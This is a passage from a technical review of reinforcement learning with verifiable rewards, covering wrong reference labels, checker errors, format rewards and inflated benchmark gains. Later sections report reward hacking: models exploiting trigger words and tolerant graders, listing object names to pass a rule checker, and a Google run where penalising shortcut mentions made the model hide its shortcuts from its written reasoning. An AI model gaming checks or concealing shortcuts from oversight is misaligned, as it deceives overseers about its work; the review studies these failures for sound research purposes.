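Active errors did more harm than inactive ones at every error rate, although the difference was under 2 points between 30% and 70%. The difference was larger on three tests outside mathematics, at 8 points when 70% of the answers were wrong. At 90%, active errors left the model worse than before training, while with inactive errors it still gained 11 points from only 80 correctly labelled problems.

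Inactive errors still hurt performance, and a shortage of usable problems may not fully explain why. In a larger run, a mix of 2,000 correctly labelled problems and 2,000 inactive ones gave 40.5%, less than the 44.5% from 720 correct and 80 inactive ones. Unless that difference is due to chance, the proportion of bad problems matters as well as the number of good ones.

Early in training, accuracy rose on the wrongly labelled problems almost as fast as on the others, presumably because skills learned on one problem carry over to others. Yang and colleagues used this to repair the labels. They replaced a problem's reference answer with the model's most common answer if that answer stayed the same and became more frequent. With half the labels wrong, this raised the average from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive errors and from 35.5% to 41.9% for active ones. With 90% active errors, it recovered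 only 3.4 points. The method depends on the most common answer being right, so it can entrench a mistake that the model makes consistently.

### Labels made from a model's own mistakes

An earlier study by Shao, Li and colleagues had suggested that wrong labels hardly matter. They collected answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that didn't match the reference answers in DeepScaleR, then trained the same model with those answers as the labels. Its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5 points of what it reached when trained on correct labels.

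In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) read 20 of these supposedly wrong labels and found that 8 were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, used Math-Verify and GPT-5 to compare the labels with the lists, and excluded 16.4% of the labels as a result. In 9.0% of the dataset, the original reference answer was incomplete, for example because it gave only one of several valid solutions. The other exclusions were equivalent answers that the original check had failed to recognise. These false negatives had contaminated an experiment about wrong answers. In a final sample of 100, they found no mistakes by the GPT-5 judge, which puts its error rate below about 3%.

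They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again, using the remaining 12,769 problems and GRPO with groups of 16. The more labels were wrong, the more accuracy the model lost compared with training on correct labels:

| Share of wrong labels | Loss in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points on average |
| 50% | 3.1 to 7.3 points, across five variants of GRPO |
| 100% | 9.8 points on average |

Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole difference from the earlier study. If the loss grows roughly evenly as the share of incorrect labels rises from 10% to 100%, making 16.4% of the labels correct would recover about 1.5 points, but the gap on MATH-500 widened by at least 4 points, from under 5 to 9.0.

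The model trained entirely on wrong labels beat the untrained model when each had a single attempt per problem. With several attempts, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. It also did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, so the gain on single attempts is weak evidence that it learned any mathematics.

None of this was visible in the reward. The average training reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, because the wrong labels were mistakes the model already tended to make. Its responses were also shorter with wrong labels, averaging 932 tokens on the AIME, compared with 1,343 with correct labels.

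Labels that were random whole numbers did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained accuracy. A likely reason is that the few responses matching these labels were nearly all wrong. A random number seldom matches any response, so most groups should produce no update. The rare matches each get a large advantage, so they would have supplied most of the training signal.

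Real datasets contain a mixture of errors, and not all of them match the mistakes a model makes most often. Zhu and Kang therefore also tested errors made by people. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The checker runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. Zhu and Kang checked the references by hand and corrected 372 of them, or 62%.

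They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the corrected version were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points more accurate on a test set whose errors another team had corrected. The models came from four developers and were larger than those in most RLVR experiments, so this is stronger evidence about ordinary training than the experiments with artificial labels provide. But the original dataset was unusually faulty, and the losses would probably be smaller if only a few percent of the reference answers were wrong.

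### Why random flips can look harmless

These losses seem to conflict with models' tolerance for random grading errors. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, their model lost only about 4 points on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the kind of error. Random flips don't favour any particular wrong answer, whereas a faulty reference answer rewards the same mistake each time the problem appears. If several reference answers contain a similar mistake, such as forgetting to add 1, the model can also start making it on problems with correct references.

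The error rates also differ, and the conflict is smaller when they are similar. Training with half the labels wrong lowered the score of Zhu and Kang's model by 3 to 7 points, while reversing the rewards for half the questions stopped Lv and colleagues' model from learning. J predicts that the reversed rewards would do more harm. If half the reference answers are wrong, and each wrong one matches half of the wrong responses to its problem, the checker rejects 50% of correct answers and accepts 25% of wrong ones. J is then 0.25, compared with 0 when half the rewards are reversed. If every reference answer is wrong, J falls to −0.5, a level at which random errors would also make a model worse.

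J doesn't measure where the errors are. Zhu and Kang tried the correction that Cai and colleagues designed for noisy rewards, using the true share of wrong labels, but it didn't reliably help. The correction adjusts rewards the same way for every problem, so when a problem's reference answer is wrong, training still rewards the wrong response.

### Do grading errors cluster within a group?

If errors belong to problems, they should occur together in the responses to the same problem. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for this pattern in 24,998 groups of eight responses by Qwen2.5-1.5B to problems from three mathematics collections. The measure is the intraclass correlation:

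(B − W) / (B + (k − 1) · W)

Here k is the group size, B measures how much the error rate varies between groups, and W measures how much verdicts vary within them. Suppose a checker makes a total of eight errors across ten groups of eight verdicts. If all eight errors fall in one group, W is zero and the correlation is 1. If six fall in one group and two in another, the correlation is 0.55. If eight groups have one error each, the correlation is slightly below zero, because the errors are spread more evenly than expected by chance.

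Xin's estimate was 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.56. At 0.53, eight verdicts give about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones (8/(1 + 7 × 0.53)).

The correlation depended strongly on the form of the answer:

| Form of answer | Correlation within groups |
|---|---|
| Number with a unit written as text | 0.00 |
| Answer with extra whitespace | 0.09 |
| Fraction | 0.47 |
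| Other symbolic expression | 0.59 |
| Interval or ordered list | 0.66 |
| Square root | 0.69 |

This makes sense if a stray space appears by accident in one response, while a problem whose answer is an interval tends to get an interval in all eight responses. The whitespace and punctuation errors that dominated Xin's earlier audit are therefore not the most likely to affect a whole group.

Differences in difficulty between problems could produce the same correlation without any link between the errors. If a checker erred on 10% of responses to half the problems and 80% of responses to the other half, with every verdict otherwise independent, the correlation across all groups would be about 0.5. Xin acknowledges this but doesn't separate the two explanations. Sorting by answer form only partly separates them, since problems whose answers are square roots may also be harder.

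A more basic limitation is that the estimate relies on checkers' verdicts and reference answers, not human labels, and the paper doesn't explain how it distinguished grading errors from wrong responses. If some of the counted errors were the model's own, the 0.53 would partly measure how consistently a small model fails hard problems. Xin also found that about 65% of the groups had eight equal rewards, compared with about 9% expected if every problem were equally hard, but varied difficulty would produce many such groups even with a perfect checker.

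The study also found that switching between four rule-based checkers changed the sign of at least one advantage in no more than 0.83% of groups. On these responses, the choice among those checkers would seldom have changed the direction of an update. However, the four could make the same mistakes, and they all used the same reference answers.

### Training only on problems that are easy to grade

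Developers often avoid grading errors by choosing problems whose answers are simple to compare. They can discard the others or rewrite them, and *DAPO* did both. In its published example, the original problem is to find the smallest possible x when x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, and the reference answer is 11 − 2√6. A language model rewrote the problem to state that this answer has the form k − m√n, where k, m and n are integers, and to require the value of k + m + n instead. The new reference answer is 19.

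The reference answer in that example is wrong. The equation describes a circle with centre (11, 8) and radius √72, or 6√2, so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2. The conversion hides the mistake because 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19. A model therefore gets the reward whether it solves the problem correctly or swaps the 2 and the 6.

The rewritten question also has more than one defensible answer. Since 6√2 equals 3√8, the smallest x can also be written as 11 − 3√8, which fits the stated form and gives 22. The checker would reject 22, although the question doesn't require the radical to be simplified. After the conversion, the checker no longer has to recognize equivalent ways of writing the root, but they now make the question itself ambiguous.

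Selecting easy-to-grade problems can also leave a model less prepared for hard-to-grade ones. The table compares Xu and colleagues' run on easily graded DeepScaleR problems with their two runs on Big-Math problems prone to false negatives. It shows accuracy on the hard-to-grade questions of HardVerify-Math and the average on the three standard tests.

| Training run | Qwen2.5-7B, HardVerify-Math | Qwen2.5-7B, standard tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HardVerify-Math | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, standard tests |
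|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily graded problems | 53.01% | 47.9% | 55.82% | 56.9% |
| Hard-to-grade problems, Prime Verifier | 58.64% | 49.5% | 62.65% | 55.3% |
| Hard-to-grade problems, with TinyV | 68.68% | 49.7% | 69.08% | 56.9% |

Both models did worst on HardVerify-Math after training on easily graded problems, even though Prime Verifier made many more mistakes on the hard-to-grade set. Results on the standard tests were mixed. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the easily graded problems worked as well as training on the hard-to-grade ones with TinyV.

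The datasets differed in more than ease of grading. Xu and colleagues chose the Big-Math problems for difficulty, keeping those that Llama-3.1-8B solved in 5% to 20% of attempts, but drew the DeepScaleR problems at random. Half of HardVerify-Math also came from Big-Math. The test problems were harder than the training ones, so the two sets didn't overlap, but they probably shared topics and styles of answer. The 5.6-point difference between the first two runs of Qwen2.5-7B could therefore reflect difficulty or familiarity as much as the type of answer. A fairer comparison would use easy-to-grade and hard-to-grade problems from the same collection, matched for difficulty.

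Filtering out problems that are hard to grade removes more from some subjects than others. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Math-Verify accepted 95% of correct answers to MATH problems, so a filter need not remove much from that collection. It accepted only 47% of correct answers in general science, where the same filter could remove a large part of the subject. More accurate rewards are probably worth that loss if the model will mainly give numerical answers. For broader use, it seems better to keep the hard-to-grade problems and recheck rejected answers, as TinyV does with little extra computation.

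Neither approach reliably finds a wrong reference answer. Dropping problems that a model never solves removes many typing errors, but it keeps problems whose reference answer matches a common mistake, because the model appears to solve them. Finding those errors requires solving the problem again independently, as Zhu and Kang did with GPT-5 Pro for mathematics and by hand for SQL.

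## What happens when form itself is rewarded or penalised

A checker that rejects correct answers written as decimals still gives no reward for a wrong fraction. But some training systems also give a format reward for the layout of a response, which a model can earn without solving the problem.

### Requiring a form and paying for it

Suppose a prompt asks for the answer in a box, and the model writes eight responses, two of each kind in the table. A checker that requires the box gives 1 to a correct answer in a box and 0 to everything else. A pure format reward gives 1 to any response with a box. A third system adds two separate points, one for a correct answer and one for a box. GRPO then gives these advantages:

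| Responses | Correct answer and box both required | Only the box rewarded | One point for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, in a box | +1.73 | +1.00 | +1.41 |
| 2 correct, no box | −0.58 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 2 wrong, in a box | −0.58 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 2 wrong, no box | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.41 |

When the checker requires both a correct answer and a box, boxing a wrong answer does not raise its reward. When the checker looks only for the box, a boxed wrong answer gets the same reward as a boxed correct one, and a higher reward than a correct answer without a box.

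Adding the format and correctness points together falls between the other two schemes. If all eight answers are wrong, differences in reward depend only on which responses have a box, so the update teaches only formatting. Once every response has a box, they all receive the same format point, and subtracting the mean reward removes it, leaving only correctness to affect the update.

Training can favour format over correctness when a correctly formatted guess earns more reward than a real attempt. Suppose the model boxes its answer 80% of the time when it works through a problem and 100% of the time when it guesses. The table shows the average reward, assuming the model is equally likely to omit the box whether its answer is right or wrong.

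| Problem and approach | Correct answers | Both required | Only the box rewarded | One point for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, works it out | 70% | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| Moderate, guesses | 5% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Hard, works it out | 10% | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hard, guesses | 5% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

Rewarding an answer only if it is both correct and boxed favours working through either problem, while rewarding the box alone favours guessing on either. If correctness and boxing earn one point each, working earns more reward on the moderate problem and guessing earns more on the hard one. Lowering the format reward to less than 0.25 points would make working earn more on the hard problem too.

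Guo and colleagues trained the reward-only version of DeepSeek-R1 on the sum of two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers and one for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. The model's large gain on the AIME shows that a format reward need not hinder learning mathematics when correct answers are also rewarded. In a later stage, they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language because the model had been mixing languages. They found that this reward slightly lowered performance but kept it because it made the responses easier to read.

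### Training for format alone

The clearest example of damage comes from a small 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. The model was prompted to wrap its final answers to GSM8K problems in a pair of tags. Separate runs rewarded the tags alone, a correct answer alone, or both, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows the change over 100 steps, where an answer counts as correct if the last number in the response was right.

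| Reward | Responses with the tags | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 43.8% to 100% | 22.8% to 2.5% |
| Correct answer only | 39.0% to 6.2% | 25.8% to 33.5% |
| Mixture | 39.0% to 83.8% | 25.8% to 32.5% |

The tags-only run lost most of its accuracy in the first 20 steps, and by then 97% of responses had the tags. After that, nearly every group had equal rewards, so training had almost no signal left and could not restore the lost accuracy. In the mixed run, accuracy and format both improved.

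Each result comes from a single run with 100 training problems and 50 test problems. Treating the last number in a response as its answer agreed well with a language model's reading of 500 responses, but many of those responses lacked the tags, so the measure may be less reliable for a model that always writes them. The experiment shows that a format reward can destroy a weak model's accuracy, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

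In a larger study, by contrast, a format reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 13.8 points. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR problems and rewarded every response that contained a non-empty box.

The models differ in size and mathematical training, and the tests differ too. The small experiment was scored on the last number in each response, regardless of tags, so learning to write the tags could not raise the score. When an evaluation reads only boxed answers, a model can score higher just by using boxes, but that probably explains little of the 13.8 points. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared models before and after RLVR, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, at least 96% of the responses in which Lyu's program found an answer already contained a box before training. That figure excludes responses in which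 the program found no answer, so better formatting could still account for some of the gain.

### Why uninformative rewards raise Qwen's scores

Shao and colleagues tested several weak signals, including the format reward and the label that won a majority vote among the untrained model's own answers. The table gives the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percentage points.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
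|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Majority vote | +27.1 | not given |
| Wrong labels | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Random rewards carry no information about format, yet they did better on MATH-500 than the reward in the last row. Something other than the box must have been raising the scores, so the last row can't be read as the part of the 29.1 points that comes from formatting.

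Shao and colleagues point to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python in its working but never runs it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code reasoning in 65% of its answers on MATH-500. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, the model used code reasoning in around 90% or more of its answers.

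A change of style cannot explain the whole gain. The starting accuracy works out to 49.4%. If 90% of answers used code and neither style became more accurate, the total would be 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. Even if every answer used code, the gain would be 11.5 points, about half of what random rewards produced. The model must also have become more accurate within at least one of the styles, or its score rose for some other reason.

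In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the push towards code to GRPO's clip function, which limits relative changes in a token's probability to about 20%. A token with a probability of 90% cannot rise by a fifth without passing 100%, so only the limit on decreases affects it, whereas both limits affect a rare token. Random rewards should push a token up as often as down, but this imbalance gives the high-probability token a small net push upwards. Training thus amplifies what the model already does often, which in this model includes writing code.

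Other researchers dispute this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found the bias from clipping was too small to act as a training signal, and that random rewards also produced gains in models outside the Qwen family. They also report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark.

Memorisation of test problems is the main rival explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards, including format-only ones, push Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) partly addresses this concern by noting that the evidence of contamination concerns test sets such as MATH-500, and that its own training data aren't among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But if the model has memorised MATH-500, any training that makes it recall more would raise its score, even if the training data are clean.

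The 2025 AIME is a better test because its questions are newer than the models' training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on it, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Given this result and the poor results with Llama and OLMo2, most of the 13.8-point gain from the format reward probably comes from something particular to Qwen models and old benchmarks, rather than a general benefit of well-formatted answers.

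Changing the prompt can have nearly as large an effect as training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the task improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. If the baseline is measured with a poor prompt, gains attributed to training can therefore reflect ability that the model already had.

### How much of a gain is formatting

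A reliable way to separate formatting from correctness is to grade the same responses with and without a strict format requirement. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) does this on GSM8K. The prompt specified that the answer should follow a marker of four hash signs, and the reward required both the marker and the correct number. After 100 steps of GRPO, the responses were graded by a strict grader that accepted only answers after the marker, and by a lenient one that also took the last number in the response if the marker was missing.

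| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | 13.9 | −0.2 |

Most of the improvement came from using the marker. Rewording the prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%. When Chang and colleagues removed the marker from the reward but still required a correct answer, the model's average gain in strict score over three runs fell from 62.7 points to 7.3.

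People also judged which answer each response committed to. By their judgements, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 2 to 5 points in correct answers, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. The sample was small, and the interval around that gain runs from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 30. Even so, the judgements show that the gain under strict scoring overstated the real one by at least 34 points.

The models learned formatting on a large scale without sacrificing correctness. Wrong answers never received a reward, and three of the four models scored slightly higher under lenient grading.

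Formatting can also make it look as if training on mathematics has improved a model at other subjects. Lyu generated answers to multiple-choice questions from models before and after RLVR, then graded them with programs from public evaluation code. Several of these look for a box first. A second grader, the same for every model, accepted an answer in a box or in a plain statement such as "The answer is B". Lyu's measure is

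format gain = gain under the public grader − gain under the common grader

On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 30.6 points after training when scored by a public grader that reads only boxed answers, but by 9.8 points when the common grader scored the same responses. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the apparent improvement.

Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public graders and 4.0 with the common grader. Formatting accounted for 82% of the 22.5-point gain, or 77% when language models replaced the common grader on a sample of the responses. Among responses from which Lyu's program could read an answer, 26.6% had a boxed answer before training and 58.3% did after it. Most of the untrained models' other answers were in plain text, which a program that looks only for boxes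 misses.

The 82% depends on the choice of grader. With one public grader that also looks for answer letters in the text, the gain on Qwen2.5-7B's ARC-Challenge responses was only 1.0 point. Across all the comparisons Lyu pooled for that grader, formatting made up 56% of the gain, compared with 83% and 85% for the two graders that read only boxed answers. Lyu chose the prompts and paired the graders with these tests, so the 82% doesn't measure how much any published result is inflated. However, at least 13 of the 17 comparable results that Lyu found in recent model releases came from the same general method of reading answers out of generated text.

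Formatting accounted for only 2.1% of the gain, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%, in the one larger pair that Lyu could measure, a 32B Qwen model before and after training with *DAPO*. Before training, the model already used a box almost every time the prompt asked for one, so its formatting had little room to improve. One pair cannot show whether size, the training method or the starting model made the share so low.

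Low starting scores have inflated other reported gains too. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared their scores for untrained models with official figures. Most of the papers' scores were lower, partly because of how answers were formatted and extracted. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples, since adding examples requires no training.

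Unequal numbers of attempts have a similar effect. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran several well-known models with the same prompts, dataset versions and number of attempts, and some of the published gaps shrank or disappeared. They still conclude that RLVR is effective on tasks with checkable answers.

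### When the trained format overrides the request

Training a model to use one answer format can make it less likely to use a different one when asked. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to put its answers in a box, then asked for the hash marker instead. Before training, the model followed that request in 95.45% of responses. After training, the rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. Nearly all the responses without the marker had a box.

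The answers were about as good as before. Under Math-Verify, which looked for an answer anywhere in the response, the training format made almost no difference to GSM8K scores. But a program that expects the marker would find no answer it could use.

A model trained on GSM8K with the hash marker was tested on MATH-500 with a prompt that asked for the same marker. In 67 of 500 responses, the boxed answer was correct but the answer after the marker was wrong. One response, for example, worked out −50 but wrote 50 after the marker. GSM8K answers are plain numbers, so training had given the model little practice in copying more complicated expressions. Whether these responses count as correct depends on whether the grader reads the box or the text after the marker.

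Such conflicts do not always occur. OLMo-2-7B already followed requests for two other formats, JSON and XML, more than 97% of the time, and training on one hardly affected its use of the other.

### A penalty for mentioning shortcuts

Training can also penalise what a model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, accidentally covered the model's written reasoning.

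According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while solution features associated with it became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall in wording overstates the change in openness. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start (about 89 open and 11 silent) would have become 126 by the end (about 80 open and 46 silent). Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. Open ones would have fallen by only about a tenth, much less than the wording, probably because many responses still mentioned the shortcut but in fewer words.

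In a small example of a penalty on wording, four responses attempt a programming task. Two pass the tests with a shortcut and mention it, one passes with the same shortcut without mentioning it, and one makes an honest attempt and fails. A response earns 1 for passing and loses 0.5 for mentioning a shortcut.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned (two responses) | 0.5 | 0 |
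| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +1.41 |
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | −1.41 |

The update favours the silent shortcut over the open ones only because of its wording. This rewards form more directly than rejecting a correct decimal does, because a model that switches to fractions must still solve the problem to earn the reward. Here, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving out a few words and continue the behaviour that the penalty was meant to discourage.

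Google's run was small and did not feed into any production model, so its rates don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. But in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which supports the explanation. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

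## How accepting wrong answers changes reasoning

When a checker accepts wrong answers (false positives), a model can earn reward without solving the problem. Once the model can reliably produce answers that the checker wrongly accepts, solving the problem earns it no additional reward. False negatives don't have this effect because they withhold reward from correct work, so the model must still solve the problem to earn any.

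Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also every response that contains the word "Certainly". Of eight responses to a problem, four are correct and four are wrong. The table shows how the GRPO advantages change as more of the wrong responses contain the word.

| Wrong responses with the word | Advantage of every accepted response | Advantage of every rejected response | Average gap between correct and wrong |
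|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 1.55 |
| 2 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 1.15 |
| 3 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0 | none present | 0 |

If a checker accepts any response containing a certain word, a wrong response with that word gets the same advantage as a correct one, so training makes both more likely. Once all the wrong responses contain the word, every reward is 1 and the update stops. If the checker instead rejects decimals, the gap between reward and accuracy moves in the opposite direction, then shrinks as the model switches to fractions.

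### Near misses and trigger words

Egashira and colleagues built checkers with such faults and used the same models and decimal sums as in their tests of rejected answers. The table shows the share of correct responses to 500 new problems after training. Before training, the shares were 20.6% and 16.2%.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 85.6% | 93.5% |
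| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the correct one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random false positives did much less damage than other false positives. They also weren't clearly worse than randomly rejecting half of the correct answers, which harmed Qwen less and OLMo3-7B more. The effects of false positives and false negatives differed greatly only when the model could learn to trigger or avoid the errors.

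The correct answer to 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 is 79.637. A grader with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6, and one with a 100% tolerance accepts anything between 0 and about 159.3. By about step 50, nearly all the wrong answers were close enough to pass, and accuracy levelled off, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. Accuracy didn't collapse because the models still had to do roughly the right sum. But OLMo3-7B solved only 68% to 70% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, down from 75.8% before training.

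The two trigger words had very different effects because the models answered differently with each one. With "Certainly", they usually began with the word and then worked through the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote code-like text followed by an invented output. One such response to the sum above gave about −33.05. Training rewarded this habit until the models could hardly add, which Egashira and colleagues call collapse. The patterns held across three repetitions with each model and in a run with OLMo3-32B.

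### Predicting a plateau or a collapse

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain t

A*(y) is the advantage response y would have with an error-free checker. Suppose a group of four has two correct responses, with advantages of +1, and two wrong ones, with advantages of −1. If a phrase appears in both correct responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33. If it appears in one correct response and both wrong ones, the value is −0.33.

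They measured this for three-word phrases in 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo3-7B. They then trained about 60 copies of the model, each with a checker that accepted any response containing one particular phrase. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. The table gives an example of each combination.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | True reward after training | What the model learned |
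|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition step |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 | To use the phrase in mostly correct work |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 | To solve the sum without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt without answering |

Phrases associated with correct work led to plateaus, even when they were rare at first, because rewarding correct answers also made the phrases more common. Phrases associated with wrong work led to collapse if they were common and usually faded if they were rare. The faulty checker always gives a response containing the phrase a reward of 1, so that response never has a negative advantage and training never directly discourages the phrase. A harmful phrase fades only if training reinforces correct responses without it enough to displace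 it, which is presumably easier when the phrase starts out rare.

A developer could use the two measurements to look for dangerous patterns before training, but calculating the conditional advantage requires accurate grades for a sample of responses. The prediction also comes from one model and one task. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, did not fit the pattern for near misses. Its accuracy fell during training at every tolerance tested except 0.01%, where it levelled off. It never wrote "python" during training, so accepting that word did no harm.

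How often the checker accepts these wrong answers also matters. When it accepted wrong answers with "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word, probably because a model that can solve about 90% of the sums gets more reward by solving them than by using a trick that works half the time.

Occasional accurate grading also helped. With an error-free checker at every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required accurate grading at every second step. In most cases the models kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. Once every response contained the trigger, the faulty checker gave them all the same reward, which produced no update, so the model learned only from the accurately graded steps.

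### Why a narrower tolerance did more harm

Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of accepted near misses by having the checker accept only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first than the full-range one, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B.

Suppose the correct answer is 100 and a model's arithmetic is off by up to 5 in either direction. If the checker accepts 90 to 110, a model whose answers center on 100 always passes. If it accepts only 100 to 110, the same model fails about half the time, whereas one whose answers center on 105 always passes. The first checker doesn't reward precision, but the second rewards consistent overestimation. The second is therefore worse for training, even though its error rate measured beforehand would be lower because it rejects wrong answers below 100.

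### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

The same kind of plateau has appeared with a checker that researchers didn't design to be faulty. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles that describe several trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the puzzle's trains and compares the results with the labels, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

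To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and retested the same answer. A rule about red cars still works after the change, but a list of the old names doesn't. The table shows results for five models on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is the sum of the first two, which is the score the original checker would have reported.

| Model | Passed both tests | Passed only before renaming | Score without the renaming test |
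|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |

On these puzzles, the original checker would have ranked GPT-5 nano well above GPT-5. Across all the models, 40 shortcuts occurred in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones, where rules were harder to find. Some of the lists were disguised as rules, for example by calling a train eastbound if it had any one of several named cars.

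None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR took the shortcut. But they had to presume how the OpenAI models were trained, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR didn't take it either, which weakens the comparison between models trained with and without RLVR. OLMo-3.1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer than OLMo-3, took the shortcut 13 times in 1,000 puzzles.

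Their training experiment is better evidence that the checker can cause the behaviour. They trained two copies of a 7B OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with a checker that renamed the objects. With the original checker, the training reward and the true reward rose together until about step 250. The true reward then levelled off while the training reward kept rising, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With renaming, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one small model, but unlike the trigger-word runs, it involved a model finding a weakness in a deterministic program that correctly performed the test its designers had written.

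### A more accurate checker that failed in training

Huang and colleagues found a similar split when they fine-tuned the 1.5B language model from their successful hybrid checker to improve its grading. On a fixed set of answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's average recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. They then used the improved checker in a new hybrid and had GPT-4o regrade responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint.

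The training reward and GPT-4o's grades agreed until about iteration 450. The training reward then jumped, while GPT-4o's grades did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The model had learned to write outputs that the checker accepted even though they contained no real answer. The model's best checkpoint, which came before the collapse and so doesn't reflect it, averaged 55.6% on the six mathematics tests, 0.6 points above the run with rules alone and 1.7 points below the run with the original hybrid.

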